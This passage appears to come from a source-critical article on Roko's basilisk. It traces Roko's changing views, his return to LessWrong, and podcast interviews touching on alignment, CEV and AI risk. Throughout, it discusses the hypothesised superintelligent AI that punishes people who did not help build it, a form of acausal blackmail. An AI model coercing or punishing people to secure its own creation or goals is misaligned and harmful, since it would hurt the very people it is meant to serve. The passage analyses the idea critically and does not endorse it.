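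Commenters on the July post objected that an AI gains nothing by punishing anyone once it already exists, and LessWrong's own article, also called *Roko's basilisk*, includes this objection. If it is right, the danger disappears. RationalWiki attributes only the "many gods" objection to Roko. Its report is good evidence that by 2020 he saw no reason for anyone to act on the basilisk, but it doesn't show whether he still thought acausal blackmail could work.

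Even so, his reasoning had changed a lot since July 2010, when it was much like Pascal's. A commenter under his post thought that even one in a billion was too high a probability for the AI he described. According to a note in RationalWiki's article, Roko answered "Why so small?" and added that the number of lives at stake, which he put at 10⁵⁰, could outweigh such odds. One billionth of 10⁵⁰ is still 10⁴¹. This answers someone who thinks the AI is too improbable to matter, but it doesn't help against an equally improbable rival, because the same number of lives can be claimed for both.

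The basilisk is often compared to Pascal's wager. *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?*, a scholarly article, treats thought experiments about the singularity as a form of implicit religion. Bensinger had criticised the comparison in 2015. One important difference is that ignoring the threat may protect someone from the basilisk, while Pascal's God judges everyone, including people who have never heard of the wager.

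### Back on LessWrong

RationalWiki introduces Roko's December 2010 statement of regret by saying that he "has since attempted to leave LessWrong ideas behind entirely". Its only reference for this is the December comment itself, which cannot show what he did afterwards. But RationalWiki also reports the 2020 tweet, in which he was still arguing about the best-known of those ideas.

Roko returned to LessWrong in October 2020, about five months before the article's March 2021 version, when he started a page of quick takes, the site's format for short, informal posts. He may well have tried to stay away for much of the previous decade, and the word "attempted" doesn't imply that he succeeded. But repeating the sentence today gives the wrong impression.

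He also returned to the subjects he wished he had never learned about. In one comment he discussed a method of prediction that favours whichever explanation has the shortest computer program. The worry is that a short program could simulate a universe in which intelligent aliens evolve, and that the aliens could then choose its output to manipulate whoever relies on it. Roko thought this would mostly stop being a problem if the method also counted the time and memory a program uses, because simulating a universe takes so much of both. He granted that without this change the method has "some perverse and unsettling properties". The scenario is fairly similar to the basilisk, since both involve distant minds that gain power over people who model them, but he wrote about it as an ordinary technical problem.

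In July 2010 Roko wanted to replace CEV with something that could not punish people. But he has since written that computational social choice, the study of methods for combining many people's preferences, could gradually turn into CEV, and that this is how to solve "AI Goalcraft", the problem of choosing an AI's goals. He did not say there whether he still expected an AI following CEV to punish reluctant donors, or why he had changed his mind.

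As far as anyone has reported, Roko has not publicly withdrawn or repeated the regret he expressed in December 2010. His return is only weak evidence that the regret faded, since people do go back to things they regret, and he had good reasons to follow AI after 2020 regardless of how he felt about his first encounter with it.

He also calls himself a rationalist and the "inventor of the world's greatest infohazard" (information hazard) in an undated copy of his Twitter profile on the recommendation site upcarta. Taken literally, this would contradict the view that the basilisk is harmless, but it reads as a boast and probably a joke. It also claims more credit than he deserves, since the idea was not his alone.

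### The Hanania interview

The political commentator Richard Hanania interviewed Roko on his podcast some time after July 2023, when Twitter became X. They spent roughly the first 20 minutes on the basilisk, but Hanania mainly wanted to understand how cryptocurrencies work, because he had recently made money by following Roko's advice to buy Dogecoin.

In his introduction to *Understanding the Blockchain*, Hanania writes that according to Roko "one guy jumped out of a window after realizing its implications". This is a serious claim with too little support to be repeated as established fact. Hanania is paraphrasing, and he gives no name, date or place. He also doesn't say whether the man survived, how Roko heard about it, or how anyone knew the man's reason.

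If Hanania reports him correctly, Roko still believed the idea had badly hurt someone. He could believe this and also stand by the tweet, because a bad argument can frighten people as much as a good one. This is another reason to be careful with the phrase "no real threat", which could mean that no AI will punish anyone or that the idea does no harm. Roko's reported words somewhat support the first meaning and count against the second.

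Hanania also warns listeners that some people believe learning about the argument makes punishment more likely, though he does not attribute that belief to Roko. He credits Roko with the idea that work on alignment, which tries to make an AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, should not crowd out thought about which goals to give it. Roko's July post was already concerned with the choice of goals, since the AI he feared would have worked as designed.

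### Doom Debates

Roko's longest known public conversation about AI since his return is with Liron Shapira, who hosts *Doom Debates*, a podcast about the danger of human extinction from AI. The episode came out on 17 March 2025 and runs for almost two hours. They reach the basilisk after an hour and 42 minutes and spend less than 12 minutes on it.

The title of Shapira (2025), *Alignment is EASY and Roko's Basilisk is GOOD?!*, seems to suggest a remarkable change of mind, but it is not enough on its own to show what Roko now believes. "Good" could mean that the argument is a good one or that such an AI would do good, which are very different claims. Shapira's written introduction does not explain the word or quote Roko using it.

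Shapira's summary of Roko's position on AI risk is clearer, though still in Shapira's words. Roko thinks alignment is easy, but that building superintelligence could cause chaos and fighting and so poses a high near-term risk to humanity's survival. He thinks the risk is even higher if humanity carries on without AI. Shapira says his own view is very different.

Roko had earlier sounded much keener on slowing AI down. In a comment on responsible scaling policies, under which AI companies promise safeguards as their models become more capable, he quoted a statement that a long, enforced global pause in frontier AI development would reduce the risk significantly. He wrote that this "really needs to be shouted from the rooftops" and blamed politicians for failing to coordinate. He may not have changed his mind, since someone could support a pause and still think giving up AI for good would be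 worse.

Shapira also introduces Roko as an active member of the LessWrong and AI safety community since 2008. LessWrong opened in 2009, and in 2010 Roko deleted everything he had written there. RationalWiki makes his break with those ideas sound permanent, while Shapira's introduction doesn't mention that he ever left.
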